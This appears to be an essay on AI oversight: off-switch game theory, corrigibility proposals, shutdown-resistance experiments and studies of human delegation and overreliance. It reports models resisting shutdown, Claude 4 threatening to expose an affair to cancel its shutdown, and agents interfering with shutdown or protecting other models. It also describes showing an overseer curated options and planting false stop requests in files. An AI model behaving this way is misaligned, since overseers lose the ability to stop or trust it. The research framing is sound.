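Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyzed a more general case in which the system's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting is then σ²s − |μ|c, where s measures how strongly the person's willingness to allow the action rises with its value, and c is the probability that she overrides the system's best guess. Waiting is therefore attractive when the system is unsure and her choices track what is good for her, but not when the action looks clearly good or clearly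 bad and she often disagrees.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg et al., 2017) extended the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and showed that the system's choice depends on five statistics. The direction of the errors matters as well as their number. Suppose the system is 95 per cent sure that an order is good, and the head of purchasing stops 30 per cent of bad orders and, by mistake, 2 per cent of good ones. If each order is worth +10 or −10, waiting for her decision saves 0.15 on average but loses 0.19, so the system bypasses her. If she approved every order, waiting would lose nothing and the system would have no reason to disable the switch, but she would never use it.

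Bypassing a person can also be right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car is fairly sure what it should do and the child cannot judge its driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. But an overconfident system would bypass a competent adult in the same way.

The argument for waiting also assumes that asking the person has no downside. Garber and colleagues credit Freedman and Gleave with showing in 2022 that the main results need this assumption. If the system is 95 per cent sure and the person never errs, waiting is worth 9.5 and acting is worth 9. The system would therefore act alone if delay reduced the value of waiting by more than 0.5. A system with another source of information might also disable the switch, learn from that source what the person wants, and then decide for itself.

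### What obedience costs, and what a wrong model does

Designers might try to protect the off switch by making the system less sure of its own judgment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the system produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Uncertainty beyond that point makes it more likely to wait but less useful, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

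In 2017, Smitha Milli and colleagues examined the drawbacks of obedience in *Should Robots Be Obedient?*. If a person is not perfectly rational, a robot that acts on what it infers she wants can do better than one that follows her orders literally. Obedience loses 0.5 on each decision in the last row of the table above, but gains 3 in the first row. Milli and colleagues suggested that a robot should decide when to obey but lean towards obedience, partly because its model of the person may be wrong.

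Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that a wrong model can undo the main result of the off-switch game. Suppose the purchasing agent's model of what the company wants includes price and speed but not reliability. When the head of purchasing vetoes a cheap, fast and unreliable supplier, the agent can only explain the veto as a mistake. Each such veto makes it think she errs more often, which gives it less reason to wait for her. Soares and colleagues had already described an extreme version, a system that maximised people's inner satisfaction. It might be unsure which drugs were best for that purpose, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

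Carey concluded that a system should obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, for example if engineers had verified one small part of it. In the off-switch game, the switch's safety depends on the whole model of human preferences, the same model the switch is supposed to help people correct.

### When the person and the system know different things

In the original game, the person knows everything the system knows. In Garber and colleagues' partially observable version, each may know something the other doesn't. In one example, an AI assistant has to delete some files. The person's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on just one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code scores zero.

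| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she learns nothing about the code from being asked. She expects −1 on average on version 1.0 and refuses, and she expects +2 on version 2.0 and agrees. Their average score is (−1 + 5)/4, or 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4, or 7/4, if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. She then knows that she is being asked about the newer code, and refuses only when it would crash her computer. Under the best plan, the assistant therefore bypasses a rational person half the time, even though they share the same goal.

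If either the AI system or the person knows everything the other knows, or can be told all of it, that side can make every decision without loss. A system therefore never needs to defer to a person who can tell it everything, and it can always defer to a person if it can tell that person everything.

Between these extremes, giving the person better information can make the assistant defer less, because asking also works as a signal. Garber and colleagues show this with a computer that may run version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. If the person sees only the first digit, the best plan is for the assistant to ask every time, which gives an average score of 1. If she sees the whole number, asking every time gives an average of 7/6, but the two can reach 4/3 if the assistant runs one type of code without asking and asks only about the other. She then knows which type she is judging, which is when the full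 version number helps her most.

Letting the assistant send a message does not always restore deference. If it can choose from only a few messages, adding one more may allow a better plan in which it acts alone more often. Garber and colleagues construct games in which the assistant always asks at first, but almost never asks once it can send one additional message.

A person may also overlook what the assistant's choice to ask implies. Giving her better information can then lower their joint score, so the assistant may do better by leaving her less informed. All these results assume that there is only one decision, that the person is rational, and that answering takes no time or effort.

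### Designs that do not depend on the system's view of its overseer

In the off-switch games, the system leaves the switch working because it expects the person's decision to be worth having. Other researchers have tried to protect the switch without relying on that expectation.

In 2023, Carey and Tom Everitt proved that a system's expected value to people is at least zero if three conditions hold, a combination they call shutdown instructability. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* restates the conditions for the partially observable game. *Obedience* means that the system always shuts down when the person tells it to. *Vigilance* means that she tells it to shut down whenever, given what she knows, the expected result of continuing is worse than that of stopping. *Caution* means that immediate shutdown does no harm on average. The guarantee holds because the person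 stops whatever she should expect to be harmful, and the system then shuts down safely.

Only obedience is a condition on how the system responds to an order. Vigilance requires the overseer to act correctly on what she knows, but not to know much. The head of purchasing is vigilant if she approves a long contract when she has no price forecast and such contracts pay on average. If she overrates them, she approves contracts she should stop, and the guarantee fails. The caution condition fails if shutting down the agent would stop the factory. Nayebi adds that such approaches assume access to an explicit measure of human utility, which is hard to supply in practice.

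Nayebi's own design scores the system separately on five things, in order of priority: waiting for the person's decision, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task cannot make up for a safety failure. Suppose the action is again worth +10 or −10, waiting adds 100 to the system's total, acting alone subtracts 100, and the other safety scores have small enough weights. The system then waits, however confident it is and however often the person errs. The company bears any resulting loss in full. If the person decides by tossing a coin, an action that is 95 per cent likely to be good is worth 4.5 to the company on average, instead of the 9 it would be worth if the system acted alone.

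Nayebi proves that a system with these scores defers in a single decision, whatever each side knows, so the reversals that Garber and colleagues found do not occur. If the system has learned its scores imperfectly, or plans imperfectly, the chance of a violation grows in proportion to the errors. Another result covers a series of decisions and systems that create other systems. Nayebi also proves that corrigibility does not guarantee benefit, because a system can wait every time and still do harm if the person approves harmful actions. The proof that people benefit therefore also assumes vigilance and caution.

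These proofs assume that each of the five scores measures the right thing. The truthfulness score, for example, checks whether every statement is true, so a purchasing agent that showed the head of purchasing only three of 40 suppliers could pass if everything it said about those three was correct. This is a form of Soares and colleagues' objection to penalties, that a system can satisfy a definition while defeating its purpose. Nayebi points out that the usual training methods for language models merge all norms into a single learned score, so a company could not simply add this ranking of scores to a model it rents. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether a system altered by an attacker will ever violate corrigibility, although checks over a limited period are feasible.

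Thorstad explains a theorem that the philosopher Elliott Thornley published in 2024 about when a system will tamper with its shutdown button. The system can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. The theorem assumes that the system's preferences are consistent in several standard ways and that it has no objection to tampering as such. Under these assumptions, the system will try to prevent a press if it prefers what would happen without one, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what would happen after one.

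Thornley therefore proposes systems that have preferences only between futures of the same length. Such a purchasing agent would prefer a good week of buying to a bad one, but would have no preference between working for a week and working for a month. It would have no reason to give up anything to keep running longer. In 2026, Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents to behave this way in a grid world, where an agent collects coins and can press a button to delay the end of the game. The agents learned to choose between short and long games almost at random, and to collect nearly as many coins as each game's length allowed.

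Thorstad objects that choosing at random between short and long games can lose a lot of value. If a short game offers 1 coin and a long game offers 100, an agent that chooses each half the time collects 50.5 on average, whereas an ordinary agent would press the button and collect 100. He calls this loss a safety tax, and notes that Cullen and colleagues recognise the problem. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on how strongly systems would resist shutdown without this training.

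Thorstad also questions whether the theorem describes a system that someone has asked to stop. A dog may prefer eating something foul to leaving it alone, but still drop it when told. A system might likewise prefer to continue until someone asks it to stop. The request is evidence that continuing would be harmful, and the system may also value doing what people ask. Thornley argues that it would be hard to train an aversion to tampering with the button. Thorstad replies that such training is necessary only if systems are already inclined to ignore people's warnings. His point about evidence uses the same reasoning as the off-switch game and has the same weakness, because a system that is very confident, or that thinks the person often errs, may learn little from the request.

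### Do current models stop when told to?

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and announced partway through that the next request for a problem would shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it kept answering problems after that. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the instruction took priority over everything else.

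*The Law of Stop* also reports that most models resisted more often when the instruction appeared in the system prompt rather than in the user's message. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, which rank above anything the user types. The paper concludes that models weigh even a firm instruction against other considerations, which Nayebi's separate scores are meant to prevent.

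In 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that conflicting instructions had confused the models. The user had told them to solve the problems but also to allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda stated clearly that shutdown came first and explained how to comply, all three models they tested stopped resisting. The resistance did not return even when the models were told that a more capable system would replace them, which is when a wish to survive should have had the most effect.

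This is good evidence against a strong general drive for self-preservation in those models. It is weaker evidence against the argument from fixed objectives, which does not assume such a drive. A model that avoids shutdown to finish maths problems set by the user behaves as that argument predicts. The clearer instructions easily outweighed that goal, but somebody had to foresee the conflict to write them. An overseer cannot foresee every conflict, for the same reasons that contracts are incomplete. Thorstad adds that Schlatter and colleagues studied a single task in which nothing important was at stake, and that most of the resistance that remained after the instruction to comply came from one model.

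Ambiguous instructions seem less likely to explain the blackmail in an experiment that Hadfield and Koh cite. Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave fictional emails to Claude 4, which implied that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at five o'clock. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. However, a model may treat such a dramatic story as a role to play.

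In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to avoid this problem by using routine, low-stakes office tasks. Each task had an approved procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade. In one, the agent had to finish some analyses before the machine it was using shut down, and the shortcut was to interfere with the shutdown. Ten models took shortcuts in 5.1 per cent of 1,680 runs, and two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these cases. When the approved procedure could not succeed, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points. Stressing that success was critical had no comparable effect. Some shortcuts involved money or accounts, so these figures do not measure resistance to shutdown alone, but they do suggest that models break rules mostly when they cannot finish the task any other way.

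*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study that Thornley co-wrote, appeared in October 2026. It inserted a request to stop at ten points in records of AI agents at work and observed what each model did next. The six versions of the request included a plain order to stop, a cancelled task and a budget warning. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from a trusted operator. In 63,000 tests of seven models, the models did not comply in 0.8 per cent of responses for repairing software, 3.6 per cent for work on a command line, and 1.4 per cent for conversations with real developers.

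For comparison, Biyani and colleagues ran a smaller test with no way to check the request. They also hid unauthorised requests to stop in files and query results that the agents read, where the correct response was to carry on. The command-line results differed greatly between models:

| Model | Did not comply, with signature check | Did not comply, without check | Stopped for a planted request, without check |
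|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When models could not check whether a request was real, those that readily obeyed real requests usually obeyed false ones too. Fable 5 ignored nearly all the false requests but also 23 per cent of the real ones, and it obeyed every real request once it could check them. Some of what looks like resistance to an overseer may therefore be doubt about who is giving the order. A formal right to stop a system is of limited use if the system cannot recognise who holds that right.

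Doubt does not explain every case, because in the conversations with developers 60.8 per cent of the non-compliant responses came after the check had confirmed the request. Some models wrote that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. Kimi K3 treated a budget warning that told it to stop as a reason to hurry. DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to comply in 1.6 per cent of tests near the start of a software repair and 6.1 per cent near the end. The reasons the models gave may not be the real causes, and in software repair about half of the non-compliant responses gave no reason.

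A response in this test could count as noncompliant just for asking for a delay or continuing to work, so the rates do not measure how often a model would sabotage a shutdown. Continuing without comment is still a problem for an overseer. In the software and command-line tests, most noncompliant responses just issued the next command, and a company that watched only for explicit refusals would have missed them.

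A system may also interfere with another system's shutdown. Fortune (2026) describes a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models, and did so more often when they knew that other models existed in the scenario. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned this from human behaviour or may be generally averse to harming other agents. Thornley's proposal concerns how long a system itself keeps running, so it might not remove a motive to protect other systems. If the pump company asked a second AI system to watch the purchasing agent and stop it when necessary, the company would also depend on the second system being willing to stop the agent.

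## Do human overseers know enough to overrule?

A working off switch is useful only if the overseer can tell when to press it. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts that she will overrule a subordinate's proposal when she has learned enough to prefer another option, approve it when she hasn't, and investigate less when the subordinate probably knows the answer. Economists have tested these predictions in experiments with pairs of people, and newer experiments test how people handle advice from an AI system.

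### The authority model in the laboratory

*The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) turns the model into a card game, played mainly by students in Zurich. A principal and an agent see 36 cards. One lies face up and pays each of them 10 points. Of the 35 face-down cards, one pays the principal 40, another pays the agent 40, and the other 33 pay nothing. Each player chooses an effort between 0 and 100, which is their percentage chance of learning what every card pays. The cost rises with the square of the effort, reaching 25 points at 100. The player without the right to choose then recommends a card, and the other player picks one.

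Before any of this, the principal decides whether to keep the right to choose or give it to the agent for that round. Fehr and colleagues set her payoff from the agent's favourite card at 20 points for some groups and 35 for others. To earn as many points as possible, the principal should always keep the right if that payoff is 20 and always give it away if it is 35.

| Agent's favourite pays principal | Principal's favourite pays agent | Should give the right away | Gave it away | Principal's points if she kept it | Principal's points if she gave it away |
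|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | Never | 16.3% | 18.3 | 17.6 |
| 20 | 20 | Never | 13.9% | 19.0 | 15.0 |
| 35 | 35 | Always | 35.5% | 19.1 | 24.9 |
| 35 | 20 | Always | 42.7% | 18.4 | 26.6 |

Once the players had searched, they behaved almost exactly as Aghion and Tirole predicted. Principals who held the right to decide and knew the cards chose their own favourite every time. Those who knew nothing followed the agent's recommendation 94.1 per cent of the time. This rubber-stamping was sensible here, because agents who had learned nothing nearly always admitted it by recommending the face-up card. The AI agents that Guo and colleagues tested, however, often hid such failures.

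The principals' decisions about giving the right away fitted the theory much less well. They kept it in about six out of ten rounds in which they would have earned more by giving it up. This was not because they underestimated their agents. Fehr and colleagues asked each principal how hard she expected the agent to work, and calculated her expected earnings from the answers. By that measure, 68 per cent of the decisions to keep the right were mistakes in the third group, and 92 per cent in the fourth. In a longer version with 50 rounds and a bigger reward for delegating, principals still gave the right away only 56.5 per cent of the time in the second half.

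Part of the reason seems to be that people hate being overruled. Once a principal has delegated, knowing the cards doesn't change the points she gets from the agent's favourite. But principals who knew what they had missed were less likely to delegate in the next round than those who didn't. In another version, a principal who delegated never learned the cards, so nobody could overrule her. Principals delegated more often in that version, although delegating paid them less. Fehr and colleagues suggest that people keep control to avoid regretting that they gave it up.

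Holding the right also made people work harder. When the principal keeps the right in the second group, the theory predicts an effort of 55 from her and 25 from the agent. Actual principals chose about ten more and agents about ten less. Depending on the group, between 30 and 50 per cent of subordinates made no effort, which was almost never in their interest. If the principal's effort was 65, an agent in the second group could have spent 0.06 points on an effort of 5 and gained about 0.5 points on average.

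People cling to a right to decide and work harder than they need to when they have it, which is somewhat reassuring for human control. But in this game anyone could learn every card for 25 points, and each principal had one decision to make at a time. The head of purchasing has 300 orders waiting, and however hard she works before her meeting, she can't find out how many seals the company will need in three years. She might be as reluctant to give up her veto as the students were to give up theirs, and still approve whatever the agent proposes.

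### Why a better AI can leave people knowing less

In some workplaces, an employee's knowledge now matters only if the AI system has no answer. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model to this case. An organisation has an AI system and an employee, and chooses which of them gets the final say. The system finds the organisation's favourite project with probability E, at no extra cost. The employee has her own preferences and must make an effort to learn the payoffs, which she does with probability e.

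The better the system is, the less often her work changes the outcome, so the less of it she does. Suppose that her favourite supplier is worth 80 per cent as much to the pump company as the company's own favourite, and that the company's favourite is worth half as much to her as her own. If her effort costs e²/2 and her favourite is worth 1 to her, she chooses e = 1 − E when the AI has the final say and e = 1 − 0.5E when she has it. The company then gets the following payoffs, where 1 is the value of its own favourite:

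| AI knows the answer (E) | Her effort if the AI decides | Company's payoff | Her effort if she decides | Company's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.73 | 0.7 | 0.74 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.90 |

An AI that has the answer 40 per cent of the time leaves the company worse off than having no AI. The AI is worth having only if it has the answer more than 75 per cent of the time, and at that point the company does best to let it decide. The whole loss arises because the head of purchasing searches less when she has the AI, and so finds out less herself. If she kept searching as hard as before, every improvement in the AI would benefit the company.

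Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may prefer a less reliable system than it could have, or even a biased one. If the employee has the final say, the organisation could use a system that recommends options she particularly dislikes, so that she works harder to avoid relying on it. They call this "antagonistic AI". The pump company could do this with an agent that always suggested the supplier the head of purchasing can't stand.

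In the model, an AI system makes no recommendation when it doesn't know the answer. This assumption favors AI, because a real system may give a wrong answer with complete confidence. The employee's loss of knowledge is then more serious, since she is the person who should catch the mistake.

In a well-known experiment that fits the prediction, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to judge the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. According to Ethan Mollick's summary, quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024), recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a low-quality AI or none. A later, larger experiment on fact-checking also found that people work less when an AI seems confident, but the consequences were much milder.

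### Two ways to get it wrong

Someone who checks an AI system can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one, and older studies found people doing both. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes several of these studies. In a 2020 study, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. In a 2018 study by Stevenson, Kentucky judges adjusted to a risk-scoring tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier practices. In 2019, Green and Chen gave people pretrial case files with and without a risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity.

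Suppose a person is judging whether a claim is true and would be right 70 per cent of the time on her own. An AI that is right 95 per cent of the time disagrees with her, and their mistakes are independent. The AI is right and she is wrong in 0.95 × 0.3, or 28.5 per cent, of all cases, while the reverse happens in 0.05 × 0.7, or 3.5 per cent. So when they disagree, the AI is right 89 per cent of the time and she should give way. She should overrule it only if it is less than 70 per cent likely to be right. But if she believes that she is right 97 per cent of the time, she will overrule it whenever they disagree.

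*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found this kind of overconfidence in an online experiment. Participants judged whether statements were true or false, and some of them saw an estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o of how likely each one was to be true. When the AI was confident, participants would have been right more often if they had followed it. At least 7.7 per cent of their mistakes came from the way they combined its information with their own.

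Participants gave the AI's estimate about the right weight but trusted their own information too much. Earlier research had instead found that radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and overlooked how much the two overlapped, according to an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). The difference matters for training overseers. If the head of purchasing vetoes good orders because she distrusts the agent, the company can show her the agent's record, but that won't help much if the problem is that she trusts her own hunches too much.

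Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether it helps to withhold some information from people, as Athey and colleagues' model allows. They measured how often participants were right at each level of AI confidence, and the resulting curve bends upwards. Participants therefore did better on average if they learned that one claim was 90 per cent likely to be true and another 50 per cent than if they saw 70 per cent for both. They put in less effort when the AI was confident, but this only slightly reduced the quality of their own information, so telling them everything was still best. The loss of effort might matter more for a manager who works with the same system for years and gradually gets out of the habit of checking.

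*Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) reports a similar result from a more elaborate set-up that showed people the intermediate steps and supporting documents. The 233 participants were right 66 per cent of the time on ten fact-checking tasks, while the AI alone was right 70 per cent of the time. Participants must therefore have introduced more errors than they corrected when they overruled the AI.

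These results are evidence against human judgment, but not necessarily against a human veto, because the experiments count every mistake equally. Suppose the head of purchasing wrongly blocks ten orders for screws, delaying each by an afternoon, and correctly blocks one contract that would have lost $120,000. Ten of her 11 vetoes were mistakes, yet the company is far better off because of them all taken together. An experiment to test whether people are useful as a safeguard would have to weight mistakes by the damage they do and include some rare, very expensive ones.

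### Paying people to look

Accepting a wrong answer is sometimes perfectly rational, because advice is free and checking it takes work. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, turn this into a simple rule. Let P(AI) be the probability that the AI is right, and P(H) the probability that the person would be right if she worked out the answer herself. Let c be what the work costs her, and D how much better off she is after a right decision than after a wrong one. She accepts the advice if

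P(AI) ≥ P(H) − c/D

Suppose the head of purchasing would give up an hour of her time to get a decision right rather than wrong (D), and a proper check takes 12 minutes (c), so c/D is 0.2. If she would be right 90 per cent of the time after checking, she will approve an agent's decisions without checking them whenever the agent is right at least 70 per cent of the time, even if she knows all these figures exactly.

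Holstein and colleagues treat this as overreliance, but whether it is depends on whose losses count. If only an hour of her time is at stake, she is right not to spend 12 minutes on a small improvement. Her choice becomes a problem when the company stands to lose more than she does. With the seal contract, the difference between a good decision and a bad one is $150,000, so the company would want her to check even if checking made her only slightly more reliable than the agent.

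As a remedy, they propose a bonus for people who work out the answer themselves and get it right. A bonus of c/P(H) exactly cancels the cost of the effort. In the example, that is about 13 minutes' pay for every order she checks and gets right. With this bonus, she would accept the agent's proposal only when the agent was more reliable than she was.

An experiment tested this on 180 people, who had to identify what was in 30 distorted photographs. Ten were easier for people than for the AI, ten were easier for the AI, and ten were about equally hard. One group earned 6 pence for every right answer. A second group earned 3 pence for every right answer, plus another 3 if they had worked it out themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus 6 for working it out themselves, but only on photographs where the AI's confidence was low. Nobody in any group could earn more than £1.80.

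The targeted bonus reduced overreliance and made people and AI together more accurate. The flat bonus backfired because people put earning the extra money ahead of getting the answers right. A company that simply rewarded its managers for reviewing orders themselves might therefore get many reviews of orders for screws, which are easy to get right.

Changing what raters see may also reduce overreliance on AI more than paying them for accuracy. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes raters who received different kinds of AI help, some of them with a bonus for correct ratings. The bonus made raters without any help more accurate on the examples the AI got wrong. But raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and judgments together still relied on it too much on those examples, even with the bonus. Raters who saw only the search results and evidence showed no sign of overreliance, so the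 AI's reasoning and judgments seem to have caused the problem.

### Does less checking mean less control?

A person who checks an AI agent less may still oversee it well. Someone who has used one for a while may stop approving each step, let it run, and interrupt when something looks wrong. If she has learned where the mistakes usually are, she may be overseeing it better than a beginner who approves every action.

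The fact-checking experiment supports this reading up to a point. Agarwal and colleagues compared five ways of dividing the work. The most accurate was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and give people the rest along with its assessment. Leaving out the assessment made no detectable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from sending people the right cases. If a person had to decide every case, showing her the AI's full assessment worked best, although a signal with three levels worked about as well. Showing her no AI information was significantly worse.

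The same arithmetic applies to the pump company. If the head of purchasing spends an hour on 300 orders, she has 12 seconds for each. If she lets 290 through unread and spends the hour on the ten long contracts, she has six minutes for each. The number of orders she personally approves falls by more than nine-tenths, but the company is probably safer.

But counting approvals and interruptions can't show whether this is happening. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful. One user interrupts it 30 times and stops 15 of the harmful actions. Another also interrupts it 30 times, mostly because it is slow or has misread a request, and stops two of the harmful actions. Their logs look the same, so to tell them apart, someone has to examine a sample of the actions each user let pass. A user who switches from approving actions to interrupting them also gives up her veto over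 anything the agent can finish before she reacts.

Selective checking also needs a good way to choose which decisions to check. Agarwal and colleagues assume that the AI's confidence is calibrated, meaning that 90 per cent of the claims it rates as 90 per cent likely are true. The targeted bonus in the photograph experiment also relied on this. A purchasing agent that has learned to favour suppliers who answer quickly may be very confident about them, and a rule that sends the head of purchasing only low-confidence decisions would then miss the agent's worst ones. She would do better to choose orders by features the agent can't influence, such as how much money they commit and whether she can cancel them.

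Random checks are safer against such a bias, but many are needed. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates a market in which a platform and its sellers exploit AI shopping agents' tendency to favour products in certain positions on the page. In the simulation, the consumer sometimes ignores the agent and picks the best product herself.

| How often the consumer overrides the agent | Remaining harm | Reduction in harm |
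|---|---|---|
| Never | 37.1% | – |
| 10% | 33.7% | 9% |
| 20% | 29.7% | 20% |
| 30% | 24.5% | 34% |
| 50% | 15.1% | 59% |

The paper considers an override rate of 10 to 20 per cent realistic, which would remove at most a fifth of the harm. Even this is optimistic, because the simulated consumer always knows which product is best. The paper recommends correcting the agents' bias instead. But the result assumes that overrides fall on purchases at random and affect only those purchases. If a company's random checks reveal that its agent is biased, the company can fix the agent, which also improves the orders nobody checked.

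People have less to add as AI models improve. Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o as the fact-checker. People would still judge a substantial share of the claims, though much smaller than before, but the result would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. The estimate is based on the earlier participants' behaviour, not on a new experiment, and it covers only true-or-false questions whose answers are already established. A decision about a three-year contract has no established answer, so nobody can easily tell whether the overseer's contribution has become negligible or the company can no longer measure it.

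### Who chooses what the overseer sees?

All these experiments gave the person a complete question, but an overseer at work often sees only the options that someone has selected for her. For example, the purchasing agent might show the head of purchasing only three of 40 suppliers. If two of the three are obviously unsuitable, she will end up with the agent's choice however carefully she compares them, and the record will show that she considered three suppliers and decided for herself.

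The company that trained the model also influences these options. *Behavioural feasible set* measures how far a customer can shift a model's recommendations by describing its situation. The experiment uses 20 business dilemmas, each with a cautious and a more commercial option. In one, tests on a food product show contamination that is below the legal limit but rising. The manufacturer can keep producing and monitor the contamination, or stop until it finds the source. Each model answered every dilemma 50 times without further context, and 50 times under each of three pressures: duties to shareholders, a financial crisis, and competition. A reversal means that a model favoured the cautious option without further context but chose the more commercial one most of the time under pressure.

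| Model | Dilemmas where it favoured caution at first | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before alignment training | 10 of 20 | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after alignment training | 19 of 20 | 8.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 25.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1.7% |

Alignment training here means a later stage of training that steers a model towards values such as safety and honesty. The two versions of Meta's Llama have the same architecture, so comparing them shows what this stage does. It also changed whose interests came first when the models ranked five groups in eight general business decisions. The version without alignment training put shareholders first 69 per cent of the time and customers 8 per cent. With alignment training, shareholders fell to 28 per cent and customers rose to 42 per cent.

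The paper also gives a way to predict which recommendations a customer can change. If a model chooses the cautious option with probability p when there is no pressure, the shift needed to reach an even split is −½ ln(4p(1 − p)). The more consistent the model's answers are, the larger this shift is, rising from zero when p is 0.5 to about 0.51 when p is 0.9 and about 1.61 when p is 0.99. In the trained version of Llama, pressure reversed the recommendation in two of the four dilemmas that needed a shift below 0.3, and in none of the nine that needed more than 1. A company can therefore ask a model the same question 50 times before buying it to get some idea of which recommendations the company's instructions will never change.

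In Aghion and Tirole's terms, part of the real authority over a decision may pass to the developer, which isn't present when the company makes the decision and may know nothing about it. *Behavioural feasible set* calls this stacked delegation, in which the manager delegates some of her judgment to the model and the developer has already decided how far the model's judgment can move.

No managers took part in the experiment, so it shows less about them than about models. It used small models and deliberately simple prompts, and a customer who explained its reasons at length might have had more success. Firmness can also be good, since many people would want a model to keep recommending that the food company stop production, however loudly its shareholders complain. A manager can also easily see and reject a recommendation she disagrees with, because both options are on the screen, but if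 the model never mentions an option, she has no recommendation against it to reject.

Approval is a real check only if the person who gives it has access to more than the proposal. In *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) argue that in research laboratories that use AI agents, whoever approves a step must be able to inspect the evidence and the objections to it, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation or pass it to someone else. Otherwise, they warn, the approval may be ceremonial, and the person who gave it may take the blame for results she couldn't control. They add that explanations and confidence scores have not reliably improved the joint performance of people and AI. A second AI agent that criticises the first may not help either if it has no authority to stop the work.

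They propose their framework but don't test it. Still, the pump company might apply it by following the example of the raters who did well with bare evidence. The head of purchasing could get all 40 suppliers' price lists from a source outside the agent's control, look at a few that the agent left out, and form her own view before reading the agent's recommendation.

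## When does overruling an AI cost too much?

Suppose the head of purchasing compares the price lists herself and discovers that the purchasing agent has been buying seals from a supplier that overcharges. The agent will stop as soon as she tells it to, but she may still do better to leave the orders alone, because by the time she finds the mistake, the company may lose more by reversing them than by keeping them.

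### When the agent acts first

Aghion and Tirole extend their model to this case and call the extension contingent delegation. The agent starts a project without asking. The principal evaluates it afterwards and can stop it, but she loses an amount c by doing so, so she overrules him only when a better project would gain her more than c. Their examples are a president, who can lose power only through a burdensome impeachment, and a company's managers, who may lose control after a takeover.

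Suppose the head of purchasing finds 100 bad orders in a year, 90 of them ordinary and ten serious. Reversing an ordinary one gains the company $2,000 and reversing a serious one gains it $20,000, before subtracting the cost of the reversal.

| Cost of each reversal | Orders worth reversing | Net gain over the year |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | All 100 | $380,000 |
| $1,000 | All 100 | $280,000 |
| $5,000 | The 10 serious ones | $150,000 |
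| $25,000 | None | $0 |

She has the same right to reverse an order in every row. When reversing an order costs $5,000, the agent has real authority over ordinary orders. When it costs $25,000, the agent has real authority over all orders, even though she knows exactly which ones are bad.

Aghion and Tirole see contingent delegation as a compromise. An agent who expects most of his choices to stand has more reason to look for good projects than one who needs approval every time, but less than one whom nobody can overrule. An AI agent may not need that incentive, but a company still saves time by letting it act first.

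Part of c may be a payment to someone else, such as severance pay for a dismissed executive. If the agent's provider charges the pump company $40,000 to cancel, the provider gains what the company loses, and the two can bargain over the sum, but nobody gains from an idle assembly line. The model also treats c as fixed, but the cost of stopping an AI system often rises the longer a company uses it.

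### Why stopping gets more expensive

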